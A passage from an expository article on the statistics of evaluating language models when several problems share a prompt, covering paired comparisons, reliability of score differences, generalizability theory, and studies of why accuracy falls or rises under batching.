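When a prompt contains several problems, it is natural to group the results by prompt, but this is not always enough, because prompts that share a review are not independent. A tester can avoid this overlap by using each review only once at each task size, but that limits the number of large prompts. SST-2 has only enough reviews for 18 non-overlapping prompts of 100 reviews each.

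### Comparing answers to the same problems

Overlap can also make a comparison more precise. If two formats use the same problems, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of its effect disappears when the tester subtracts one from the other. The standard error of the difference is

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the scores on individual problems in the two formats. Suppose a model classifies 80% of 1,000 reviews correctly one at a time and 77% in batches. If the tester ignores that the reviews are the same, the standard error of the 3-point loss is 1.8 points, and luck remains a plausible explanation. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 1.3 points, and the loss becomes statistically significant (own calculation, which ignores grouping by prompt). Miller recommends this for comparing two models, but it works equally well for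 one model in two formats.

Wang and colleagues' design suits a paired test, since batch classification and the two listing tasks use the same sets of problems. But they compared accuracies with the Mann-Whitney U test, which treats the two groups of scores as unrelated. This makes little difference for a 32-point loss, but a paired test could detect smaller losses that an unpaired test misses.

### Treating models and benchmarks as samples

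Neither method shows by itself whether a result extends to new models and new benchmarks. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Researchers testing whether people read nouns faster than verbs, for example, would treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but not their words. If the chosen nouns happened to be easy, repeating the experiment with the same words would give the same result with any number of new participants. To generalize about nouns, the researchers have to account for variation in both people and words.

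In the same way, one can treat Wang and colleagues' seven models and six benchmarks as two samples. The ten-problem results in Wang and colleagues' 2024 version are detailed enough for this. For each of the 42 pairings, the loss is batch accuracy minus listing accuracy. When models list one class per prompt, the average loss is 28.7 points. Differences between models account for about 41% of the variance in the losses and differences between benchmarks for 23%. The other 36% is specific to a particular pairing or due to random error. In squared percentage points, these components are 87, 49 and 76. The variance of the average loss is then

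87/7 + 49/6 + 76/42 ≈ 22

and its standard error is the square root of that, 4.7 points. The component for models is divided only by seven, because testing the same model on more benchmarks does not add another model. The total variance of a single loss is 212, so the 42 pairings are worth between nine and ten independent ones.

| Listing task | Average loss | Standard error with 42 independent pairings | Standard error with models and benchmarks as samples | Approximate 95% interval |
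|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class per prompt | 28.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 18 to 39 |
| All classes in one prompt | 9.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3 to 15 |

Allowing for the overlap roughly doubles the standard errors (own calculations). Both losses are still clearly above zero, but their sizes are much less certain. The loss on the easier listing task could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

The average loss of 3.2 points from single to batch classification is much smaller and would be more vulnerable to such a correction, especially since almost all the models did better in batches on SNLI. If its standard error were as large as 2 points, we could no longer be confident that the average model does worse in batches.

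This method also cannot detect the effect of anything the seven models have in common, because it estimates uncertainty from the differences among them. If models from 2023 and 2024 lose more accuracy than later ones, the average loss will be too high for current models, and the interval will not account for that error.

### Counting the benchmarks that show an effect

Sometimes researchers only want to know how many of the tested benchmarks show a real effect. Counting the significant results is unreliable because each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. In 2017, Rotem Dror and colleagues proposed a better way to count them for research on natural language processing.

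The tester first calculates a p-value for each of the n benchmarks and sorts them from smallest to largest. To claim an effect on at least u benchmarks, the tester multiplies the p-value in place u by n − u + 1. The result has to be no greater than 0.05, and the same has to hold for every smaller u. Here is an example with invented p-values for one model on six benchmarks:

| Claim: effect on at least | p-value | Multiplied by | Result |
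|---|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark | 0.001 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 2 benchmarks | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 |
| 3 benchmarks | 0.010 | 4 | 0.040 |
| 4 benchmarks | 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 |
| 5 benchmarks | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| 6 benchmarks | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

Five of the p-values are below 0.05, but the tester can claim an effect on only three benchmarks. This version of the method works even if the benchmarks depend on one another. Dror and colleagues also describe a more sensitive version for independent datasets, but it would be hard to justify using it for five overlapping sets of arithmetic problems. Both versions count effects only among the tested benchmarks, so they complement Clark's approach rather than replace it.

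### What varied models can still rule out

Defenders of Wang and colleagues' argument can reply that the other models are still useful even if the effective number is near two. A second model can rule out a quirk of the first as the explanation for a result, even when their errors correlate strongly. For example, Vicuna's small token limit cannot explain the general pattern on the listing tasks, because GPT-4 also loses accuracy with a limit of 128,000 tokens. This holds even if the two models learned from much of the same text.

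The reply also holds when all of one developer's models are left out. The average loss with one class per prompt is 32 points without OpenAI's models, 28 without Mistral AI's, and 25 without Meta's and Vicuna (own calculation). No single developer's training methods can therefore be responsible for the pattern.

Repeating a test with the same model cannot rule out such accidents, and it often adds little precision either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

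Which models a tester adds also matters. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. By their measure of variety, this raised the panels' effective size by 25 to 56%, and accuracy also rose slightly. The strongest models had been making many of the same mistakes. A tester who can afford one more model may therefore learn more from a weaker one with unusual errors than from another top-ranked one.

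## Consistent average effects and reliable differences between models

Adding a model with unusual errors makes an average loss more certain but doesn't make the test better at telling models apart. In the invented table of accuracies for models A, B and C, each model lost exactly four points on both benchmarks when problems shared a prompt. The loss is perfectly consistent, so it can't help anyone choose between the models. Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences. The true losses here don't differ, so the loss has a reliability of zero, however many problems the tester adds.

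### The reliability paradox

Psychologists have the same problem with laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. One large replication project found this slowdown in every attempt to reproduce it. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) asked whether tasks with such consistent effects also rank people consistently.

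They gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of 50, 62 and 42 students, who did each task twice, about three weeks apart. They then calculated the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Sensation seeking (questionnaire, three groups) | 0.87, 0.89, 0.91 |
| Stroop slowdown (two groups) | 0.60, 0.66 |
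| Slowdown from distracting arrows (two groups) | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Faster left-hand responses to small numbers | 0.22 |
| Faster recognition of a large letter than of the small letters it consists of | 0 |

The last effect was highly robust and about the same size in both sessions, but people who showed more of it in the first session were no more likely to show more of it in the second. Questionnaire scores in the first session predicted scores in the second much better, because psychologists had designed the questionnaire to distinguish between people.

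Hedge and colleagues explain that the two goals conflict. Variation between people makes an average effect less certain, so experimenters prefer tasks that affect everyone about equally. But that variation is exactly what a test needs to rank people. The same applies to nine models that lose ten points on average, if each measured loss has an error of two points (own calculation with invented figures):

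| Standard deviation of true losses | Average loss divided by its standard error | Reliability of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13.4 | 0.20 |
| 8 points | 3.6 | 0.94 |

The first group gives far stronger evidence that sharing a prompt lowers accuracy. Only the second group's losses are useful for comparing models.

An effect can be large enough to appear in everyone and still vary a lot from person to person. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes modified tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each.

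### Why subtraction makes scores less reliable

The loss from sharing a prompt is one score minus another, and such difference scores are often much less reliable than the scores they come from.

Suppose that single-problem and multi-problem scores each have a variance of 100 across a group of models. Of this, 95 comes from real differences and 5 from error, so both tests have a reliability of 0.95. Suppose also that the two scores correlate at 0.90. The variance of the difference is then

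100 + 100 − 2 × 90 = 20

Subtraction has removed most of the real variation, because a model that is strong in one format is usually strong in the other. But independent errors don't cancel. They add up to 5 + 5 = 10, which is half of the remaining variance, so the loss has a reliability of only 0.50. For two tests with equal variances and independent errors, the general formula is

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two tests − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

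With two tests of reliability 0.95, it gives these values (own calculation):

| Correlation between the two formats | Reliability of the loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.94 | 0.17 |

The loss can be reliable only if the two formats measure partly different things. If they measure nearly the same ability, as a tester might hope, their scores correlate strongly and the loss is mostly noise.

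Low reliability also hides relationships with other measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Hedge and colleagues give an example in which two measures have a true correlation of 0.7 and each has a reliability of 0.6. The expected observed correlation falls to 0.42, and the number of participants needed to detect it rises from 13 to 42. A tester who wanted to know whether models with large losses also misfile more customer complaints could therefore need more than the 34 models in REST.

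### How repeatable the losses under REST are

REST's results allow a check of whether models that lose a lot on one benchmark also lose a lot on another. Nine models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score at least 88% on single MATH500 problems. Their losses under REST range from 8 to 34 points on MATH500 and from 14 to 58 points on AMC23, and the two sets of losses correlate at 0.92. These are the correlations for all the benchmarks (own calculation):

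| Benchmark | Average loss of the nine models, in points | Correlation with the loss on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 36 | 0.92 |
| AIME24 | 29 | 0.93 |
| AIME25 | 20 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 14 | 0.41 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31 | 0.27 |
| GSM8K | 7 | −0.05 |

On the four sets of competition problems, the differences between models are clearly repeatable. The reliability paradox doesn't apply here because the models lose very different amounts. On MATH500, the losses have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, while the sampling error in one model's loss is about 2 points. This implies a reliability of roughly 0.95 (own calculation, treating the 500 problems as independent). Subtracting one score from the other also does little to reduce reliability, because the nine models' single-problem and REST scores on MATH500 are only weakly correlated (−0.24).

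The models rank differently on GSM8K, although it is also a mathematics benchmark in the same format. Seven of the nine models lose less than eight points there, so they differ less. Nemotron-Nano-8B loses the least of the nine on MATH500 but the most on GSM8K, where prompts contain up to 12 problems. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.38, which is still weak. The low correlations for science and coding are harder to interpret. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so guessing limits how far scores can fall. On LiveCodeBench, most of the nine models have REST scores close to zero. Pan and colleagues also list two different single-problem science scores for each of two models, and using the other pair raises the correlation for GPQA Diamond to 0.63.

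Even the correlation of 0.92 is uncertain. If the nine models were independent, its 95% interval would be about 0.65 to 0.98. But AReaL-boba-RL-7B and Light-R1-7B-DS are both derived from a third model in the group, and two others are versions of the same model, Efficient-R1-7B. Keeping only the parent and one version of Efficient-R1 leaves six models. The correlation across these six is almost unchanged at 0.91, but the interval widens to between 0.36 and 0.99 (own calculations).

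The losses on competition problems therefore reflect some stable property of these models, which could be an ability to handle several problems at once or a habit such as writing at length about the first one. All the benchmarks used almost the same instruction to answer the questions one by one, so the correlations can't show whether different wording would change the ranking.

### Splitting the error into its sources

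Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variance in scores among its sources. This breakdown helps a tester decide whether to add problems, rewrite the prompt or run the test again, which a single reliability coefficient can't do. To apply the theory, the tester first chooses what the scores should distinguish (here, models) and which conditions the result should hold across, such as other problems, prompts and runs.

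The losses from listing one class per prompt in Wang and colleagues' study are a simple case, with only models and benchmarks. In squared percentage points, the variance was 87 for models, 49 for benchmarks, and 76 for particular pairings and random error. A hard benchmark increases every model's loss equally, so the 49 has no effect on their order. The reliability of the differences between models is

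87 / (87 + 76) ≈ 0.53 on one benchmark

87 / (87 + 76/6) ≈ 0.87 averaged over six benchmarks

If the size of each model's loss matters, the 49 also counts as error, which lowers the second figure to 0.81. With only seven models, the 0.87 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.97 (own calculations).

The listing tasks lower all seven models' scores and also appear to separate the models fairly reliably. But models that are more accurate in batch classification lose less (correlation of −0.89, own calculation), so ranking the models by their losses mostly reproduces the ranking by classification accuracy, which the tester already had.

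With problems, prompt templates and repeated runs, the formula becomes

reliability = M / (M + MP/p + MT/t + R/(p × t × r))

for p problems, t templates and r runs. M is the variance between models. MP is the variance that arises because some models find particular problems unusually hard, and MT is the equivalent for templates. R is the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. For simplicity, the formula leaves out peculiarities of single combinations of problem and template.

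Suppose that M is 4, MP is 400, MT is 2 and R is 800. The tester can afford 2,000 answers per model (own calculation with invented figures):

| Use of the 2,000 answers | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 2,000 problems, one template, one run | 0.61 |
| 500 problems, one template, four runs | 0.56 |
| 500 problems, four templates, one run | 0.70 |

With a single template, reliability could not exceed 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, even with unlimited problems and runs. Using four templates raises reliability above 0.67 with the same total of 2,000 answers.

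The example also shows why agreement between reruns can mislead. With 500 problems, one template and one run, the reliability is 4 / 8.4, or 0.48. But two runs of that test would correlate at 6.8 / 8.4, or 0.81, because any advantage a model gets from the chosen problems and template recurs in the second run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, likewise warns that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the same prompt and model.

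*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The effects of problems, prompt variants and repetitions shrink as testers add more of them, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, does not average out. Testers need to measure it separately by comparing alternatives. In REST, Pan and colleagues used fixed rules to extract answers, but for two of the tested models they also tried extracting them with a language model. This raised the AMC23 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 36.1 to 41.1%, but that of the 32-billion-parameter version only from 86.2 to 87.5%. About four points of the gap between the two models depended on the extraction method.

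### What recent studies found

The largest application so far, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's leaderboard. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance, the model's submitter for about 9% and its architecture for 4%, while 15% remained unexplained. The differences in difficulty don't affect rankings if every model is tested on all six benchmarks. Excluding this source of variance, the submitter accounts for about 15% of the rest (own calculation). These shares don't cover variation between prompts or repeated runs.

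Changing how a model takes a test can affect rankings more. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied agents, in which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its decisions. Their main data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Rankings of model-scaffold combinations were very reliable, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models alone, across different scaffolds, had coefficients between 0.15 and 0.84. On the benchmark with the lowest coefficient, a test of using websites, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because most benchmarks had only two scaffolds, but the choice of scaffold limits reliability in the same way as using a single prompt template.

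Adding different benchmarks improved reliability more than adding tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. This supports testing on many benchmarks, as Wang and colleagues did, when the aim is to rank models across different kinds of work.

An average effect on safety scores can conceal large differences between models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The overall safety score had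 a reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether such a score is useless or highly reliable.

The evidence on wording is mixed. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compared models using 100 prompt variants and found that results varied more between subjects than between prompts. That is reassuring for a tester with only one template, but the variants changed only the wording. Moving from labelling texts to listing them changes the task itself, and Gringras found that just switching from multiple-choice to open questions moved safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so not all of the difference came from the models' answers.

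### Variation between repeated runs

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% of the variance in scores to chance differences between repeated runs when comparing models, and 1.2% when comparing reasoning strategies. Far more of the variance came from the difficulty of the problems and from models or strategies doing unusually well on particular benchmarks or problems.

But these small figures measure how much the score of a whole run shifts. If a model answers ten problems correctly only in the first run and ten others only in the second, its average stays the same. Such variation would fall into the unexplained part, which was about a quarter of the total.

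*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that answers to the same problem in a coding benchmark had intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. A correlation of 0.59 means that 59% of the variance comes from differences between problems and 41% from chance. Repeated runs reduce only the variance from chance, so unlimited runs would shrink the standard error of an average score by 23% for the least stable model and by less than 3% for the most stable one (own calculation). Reducing the rest requires more problems or a paired comparison of models on the same problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and Miller both recommend paired comparisons.

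A tester with only one run can easily mistake chance for an effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to wording, used one run for each combination of problem and prompt, and acknowledges that it can't separate the two. Multi-problem evaluation has the same difficulty. If a model gets a review right when it is presented alone but wrong in a batch, batching may have caused the error, but the model might also have got it wrong on a second attempt with the original prompt.

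### Which kind of reliability each study supports

The early work on batching doesn't establish either a consistent average effect or reliable differences between models. Cheng and colleagues found changes of a few points in either direction, and without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the models really differ in how well they handle batches.

Wang and colleagues' results support a consistent average effect for the listing tasks, but the support is weaker for ordinary batches, where the average loss was small. Their argument from consistency concerns these averages and doesn't establish whether the method ranks models reliably. The coefficient of 0.87 suggests that the harder listing task ranks those seven models reliably with that template, but GPT-3.5 changed rank under another template, which is a reason not to rely on the order in the middle of the table.

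REST has the best evidence for both a consistent average effect and reliable differences between models. Accuracy fell in 169 of 170 pairings of a model with a mathematics benchmark (own count), and on competition problems the size of the fall was a repeatable property of the model. This repeatability is limited to harder problems, because the correlation with GSM8K was near zero. Pan and colleagues averaged eight runs for each of the small contest sets. With the separate scores, one could calculate how much of each model's loss recurs on repeated runs of the same prompts.

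## What lowers scores when problems share a prompt

Each model's losses under REST on competition problems are stable, but a tester cannot infer their cause from that stability. The model may solve each problem less well when given several at once, be distracted by the longer input, run out of room for its answers, or skip questions. A score that requires every answer to be right will also fall as problems are added, even if the model solves each one as well as before.

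### How much error accumulation can explain

This last cause works like the repeated decisions in the listing tasks, where the chance of getting every item right is the product of the chances for each item. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) applies the same rule to independent questions. If a model is 99% accurate on each item and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 items right only 37% of the time (own calculation).

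Accumulation matters a great deal in multi-instance processing, where a model judges many items in one prompt and returns one combined answer, such as a count. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models on eight such tasks. The tasks included counting positive film reviews, odd numbers or mentions of people, and adding up the answers to simple sums. Each prompt contained 2 to 2,000 items (at most 200 for news articles, which are long), and only the exact total counted as correct.

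Chen and colleagues kept only items that models had judged correctly one at a time, so that failures would come from the number of items rather than their difficulty. They applied this filter with nine of the 16 models and assumed that the other seven, which are generally stronger, would have done about as well.

Success declined slowly at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items and was below 20% at 2,000. Averaged over all tasks and sizes, it ranged from 37.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 81.8% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues describe this as a gradual decline followed by a collapse. But a model whose accuracy per item never changes would produce a similar curve. The table shows how often such a model would succeed, in percent, if half of the reviews are positive and both kinds of mistake are equally likely (own calculation):

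| Reviews in the prompt | All right, at 99% per review | Count right, at 99% | All right, at 99.9% per review | Count right, at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 37 | 47 | 90 | 91 |
| 200 | 13 | 31 | 82 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 13 | 37 | 47 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 31 |

The count is right more often than the individual judgements because errors can cancel. A model that mistakes one negative review for a positive one, and one positive review for a negative one, still reports the correct total. But a single uncancelled error among 2,000 items makes the count wrong.

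A model with a constant accuracy of 99.9% per item would get the right count 81% of the time, averaged over the ten sizes that Chen and colleagues used. This is almost exactly GPT-5's overall success rate, but the comparison is rough because errors cancel less easily in some tasks, such as adding up sums. At 2,000 reviews, the same constant accuracy would give the right count 31% of the time, and the models did worse than that. Accumulated errors could therefore explain much of GPT-5's decline, but probably not all of it.

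Per-problem accuracy does not have this difficulty. A model that judges 99% of items correctly, however many share the prompt, scores 99%, because each error counts only against its own item. The losses in per-problem accuracy under REST and in Wang and colleagues' batch classification therefore cannot come from errors accumulating across items.

### Whether each item suffers

In a second version of the test, Chen and colleagues had 12 of the cheaper models write down a judgement for every item before giving the total. This showed whether a model had misjudged items, added up its judgements wrongly, or both. When prompts had more than 100 items, those with both kinds of error made up roughly 25 to 45% of failures. Adding up is therefore a separate difficulty, which does not arise when a tester scores each answer separately.

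The breakdown is not compared with what independent errors would produce, so it leaves open whether models judged items less accurately in long prompts. Another of the study's results shows that Grok 4 Fast's accuracy per item fell when items shared a prompt. It misjudged at least one item in 22.4% of prompts, and an average of 117 items in those prompts, which is about 7% of the items it received across all prompts (own calculation). When given the items one at a time, it had judged at least 97% correctly in each of the eight tasks, and the filter had then removed the ones it got wrong.

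For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same calculation gives about 0.2%, which is low enough that ordinary slips could explain it, though the model's average success rate in the main test was much lower than Grok 4 Fast's. Two models can have similar curves for different reasons, and a success rate for the combined answer does not distinguish those reasons.

### More items or more text

Adding items to a prompt also makes it longer, and many studies have found that models do worse with long inputs. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues padded every item with seven repetitions of a few irrelevant sentences beginning "The grass is green." This raised the average item length from about 136 to 326 tokens without changing the number of items. They tested the cheaper models on seven tasks, with up to 1,000 items.

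Success rates were about the same with and without the padding. Moving it to the beginning, the middle, or a random position in each item also made little difference. If length were the main cause, prompts with 100 padded items should have had success rates about as low as prompts with 240 ordinary ones.

Chen and colleagues also added prompts made from the longest and shortest items in each dataset, and found that success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. When they held the number of items fixed, the correlation with length nearly vanished, ranging from −0.05 to 0.12.

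The padding test is better evidence than the first two correlations. Length differs between tasks partly for reasons unrelated to the number of items, since a news article has hundreds of words and an odd number has only one. The correlation of −0.61 is also partly arithmetic, because each added item makes an exact total harder to reach even if the model's accuracy on each item stays the same. The padding test keeps the number of chances for error constant, so this effect cannot distort its result.

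The padding was easy to ignore because it repeated the same remarks about grass every time and was labeled irrelevant. Ten film reviews, by contrast, contain opinions that a model could attribute to the wrong film. The experiment shows that extra tokens do little harm by themselves, but it does not rule out that related material from other problems causes confusion.

### Skipped questions and endless repetition

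A model can also fail at producing the output. Pan and colleagues identified six types of error that four models made under REST on AIME24, a set of contest problems. The model may reach the output limit before finishing, repeat a phrase endlessly, ignore the required format, skip a question, work out an answer but leave it out of the final list, or make a mistake in its reasoning.

For DeepSeek-R1, skipped questions and reasoning mistakes together accounted for 42.0%, and the other types were rare. For the much smaller Light-R1-7B, endless repetition and cut-off outputs accounted for 48.9%. None of the four models broke the format rules, so difficulty with the answer format probably doesn't explain these losses.

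These percentages are probably shares of all answers, although Pan and colleagues call them shares of the performance loss. DeepSeek-R1 gets about 47.5% of the AIME24 answers wrong under REST, which is consistent with 42.0 points from skipping and reasoning mistakes and a few points from rarer errors. If the percentages are shares of all answers, skipping and reasoning mistakes make up almost nine tenths of DeepSeek-R1's errors, while repetition and cut-offs make up about 59% of Light-R1-7B's (own calculation).

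There is no matching breakdown of errors for problems given one at a time. DeepSeek-R1 gets 18% of those problems wrong, so the shared prompt does not cause all of its reasoning mistakes under REST. Skipped questions are easier to attribute to the shared prompt, because a model given only one question is unlikely to overlook it.

Raising the token limit to 128,000, the obvious remedy for cut-off outputs, made hardly any difference. Pan and colleagues tried it with only two models, the versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Across five mathematics benchmarks, no REST score changed by more than one point. The smaller model's score fell from 66.8 to 65.8% on MATH500 and from 16.5 to 16.2% on AIME24, while the larger model's score rose from 52.5 to 52.8% on AIME24.

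Pan and colleagues did not report the same test for Light-R1-7B, whose responses were often cut off. Allowing longer responses might not help that model either, since a model stuck repeating a phrase will continue until it is cut off.

The token limit is a more serious concern in Chen and colleagues' study, which allowed 20,000 tokens per response, or ten per item when there are 2,000 items. In the version that requires a written judgement for every item, each entry needs an item number, a label and punctuation, which would leave few tokens for reasoning. Nearly 30% of outputs with 2,000 items were unreadable. Some may have been cut off, but it is impossible to tell how many without a run at a higher limit.

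### Less reasoning for each problem

Models can also run short of reasoning long before they run out of room. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ConPress*, added different things to a prompt after a mathematics problem and measured how much less the model then reasoned about that problem:

| Added after the problem | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | 15% less | 9% less |
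| An instruction to be concise | 23% less | 25% less |
| "1+1=?" | 43% less | 49% less |
| A hard problem | 49% less | 46% less |

A trivial sum had almost the same effect as a hard problem, and a far greater effect than a statement or even a direct request for brevity. A second question seems to be enough to cause the reduction, since "1+1=?" needs little space to answer and the original problem comes first, so no earlier answer can have affected it. As the number of questions rose to eight, the reduction grew to 67% for the first model and 63% for the second, and accuracy gradually fell, more so for the first.

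However, shorter reasoning is not always worse. Deng and colleagues collected the short solutions that models wrote when problems shared a prompt, discarded the wrong ones, and trained the models to write similarly short solutions when given one problem at a time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then used 49% fewer tokens on average over five mathematics benchmarks and lost 0.6 points of accuracy.

In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) examined which problems models solve less often when the problems share a prompt. For each of eight models, they selected problems that the model had solved alone in three out of three attempts, and combined them in prompts of 3, 6, 10 or 20. They measured single-problem accuracy again in separate runs. These runs matter because a problem that a model solves 80% of the time will pass all three selection attempts about half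 the time (own calculation). Without them, the difference between that problem's perfect selection score and its usual 80% would look like a loss caused by sharing a prompt.

Accuracy on each problem fell on every dataset except two that need little reasoning: a set of factual questions with one-word answers and StrategyQA's yes/no questions. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points with ten problems per prompt. Li and colleagues scored each problem separately, so errors adding up across a prompt cannot explain these drops. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available space.

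The amount of reasoning per problem followed a simple rule:

reasoning with k problems / reasoning alone ≈ kᵐ

The exponent m had a median of −0.54 across models and datasets and ranged from −0.88 to −0.04. At the median, a problem gets 55% as much reasoning in a prompt with three problems as it does alone, and 29% as much in a prompt with ten (own calculation). Long and short solutions shrank by about the same proportion.

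Spending fewer tokens on each problem can explain why only some problems fail. As an invented example, suppose a model normally spends 1,000 tokens on an easy problem that needs 200, and 8,000 on a hard one that needs 5,000. With ten problems in the prompt, it might spend about 290 tokens on the easy problem, which is still enough, and about 2,300 on the hard one, which is too few. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that problems with long solutions lost the most accuracy.

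They tested the explanation in two further ways. When they cut off a model's reasoning at a fixed budget, accuracy fell in the same pattern, usually by more. When they put the vulnerable problems into smaller batches and the others into larger ones, most of the loss disappeared. On GPQA Diamond, random batches of six lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on average, while batches sized this way left it almost unchanged (+0.2) and still used a third fewer tokens.

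The first test is more informative than the second, because smaller batches should help regardless of why sharing a prompt lowers scores. Together with the "1+1=?" result, the first test makes reduced reasoning the best-supported cause of losses on hard problems. Pan and colleagues found that four times as much space changed nothing, which fits less well with their own explanation that weaker models spend too long on the first question and leave too little space for the rest.

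### When a shared prompt raises accuracy

Less reasoning could also be an improvement if models often write more than they need. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 100 problems from each of 13 benchmarks, in batches of 1, 5, 10 or 15. Between batches of 1 and batches of 15, the average number of reasoning tokens per problem fell from 2,950 to 710, while accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 75.0% to 77.1% for o1. The 95% intervals are about two points either way, so o1's result is compatible with no change.

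Srivastava and colleagues give an example of how batching can help. DeepSeek-R1 was asked to join the last letters of five names. It found the right answer within a few hundred tokens, then produced over 5,000 tokens of doubts, such as whether "é" counts as one character, until the connection timed out. The researchers counted this as an error. When the prompt also contained similar questions, the model answered all of them briefly and correctly.

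Telling a model to be brief worked much less well than batching. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, telling o1 to use at most 100 reasoning tokens reduced its reasoning by only 17% and lowered its accuracy from 96% to 45%. Putting 15 problems in one prompt reduced its reasoning by 90% and left its accuracy at 96%. The number of reasoning tokens evidently does not determine accuracy by itself.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the accuracy gains. The prompt told the models to plan ahead to "answer cheaply and efficiently", which could account for some of the shortening. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain comes from one benchmark, SciTab, where it rose from 71 to 97% while o1 rose from 70 to 71% (own calculation). DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also rose from 80 to 91% on GPQA, but under REST it fell on GPQA Diamond.

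With one problem per prompt, the two models' average reasoning token counts end in the same two decimals on 14 of the 16 tasks and subtasks, for example 1,570.80 and 1,470.80 (own comparison). Two models tested separately would almost never match this often. Unless there is an innocent explanation, the models' agreement should not count as two independent results.

Scores can also rise when a shared prompt lets a model compare items. In *Batch-of-Thought*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B answer each question separately, then review the answers either one at a time or in groups of four or eight. The six datasets covered fraudulent sellers, spam messages, medicine, science and common sense. Joint review beat separate review in 17 of the 18 model-dataset pairs. GPT-4o gained 2.6 points on average, with the largest gain on fraud detection, from 69.3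 to 74.0%. The other two models gained an average of 1.0 and 1.7 points (own calculation).

In one batch, two questions shared a story in which Betty accepted that some children had not been vaccinated and Mary found it annoying. The first question was who knew that vaccines do not cause autism, and the second was who believed that they do. GPT-4o had answered "Mary" to both. Each answer looked plausible alone, but reviewing them together exposed the contradiction, and the model corrected the second answer to "Betty".

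On a broad knowledge test, joint review raised GPT-4o's accuracy in the humanities from 82.5% to 83.7% but lowered it in mathematics from 86.5% to 85.3% and in science from 84.3% to 83.2%. Comparing a proof with three unrelated ones is unlikely to reveal a mistake in it.

These results are compatible with REST, because the models solved every problem separately and saw them together only during review. They also matter for any test that puts related problems in one prompt. If Betty and Mary's two questions share a prompt, one question gives a clue to the other, so a higher score may not mean the model understands either story better. Similar clues might have helped the models that did better in batches on SNLI in Wang and colleagues' study, although nobody has tested this.

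### One ability or several

Reduced reasoning cannot explain losses in multi-problem prompts in general. In Wang and colleagues' classification tasks, models mostly wrote labels or lists with no reasoning to shorten, and their large losses on the listing tasks have other possible causes, including the scoring rule. Skipped questions contribute to DeepSeek-R1's losses on contest problems, but in Chen and colleagues' second test, models left out the remaining items in only 171 of 4,620 prompts, almost all of which had 500 items or more.

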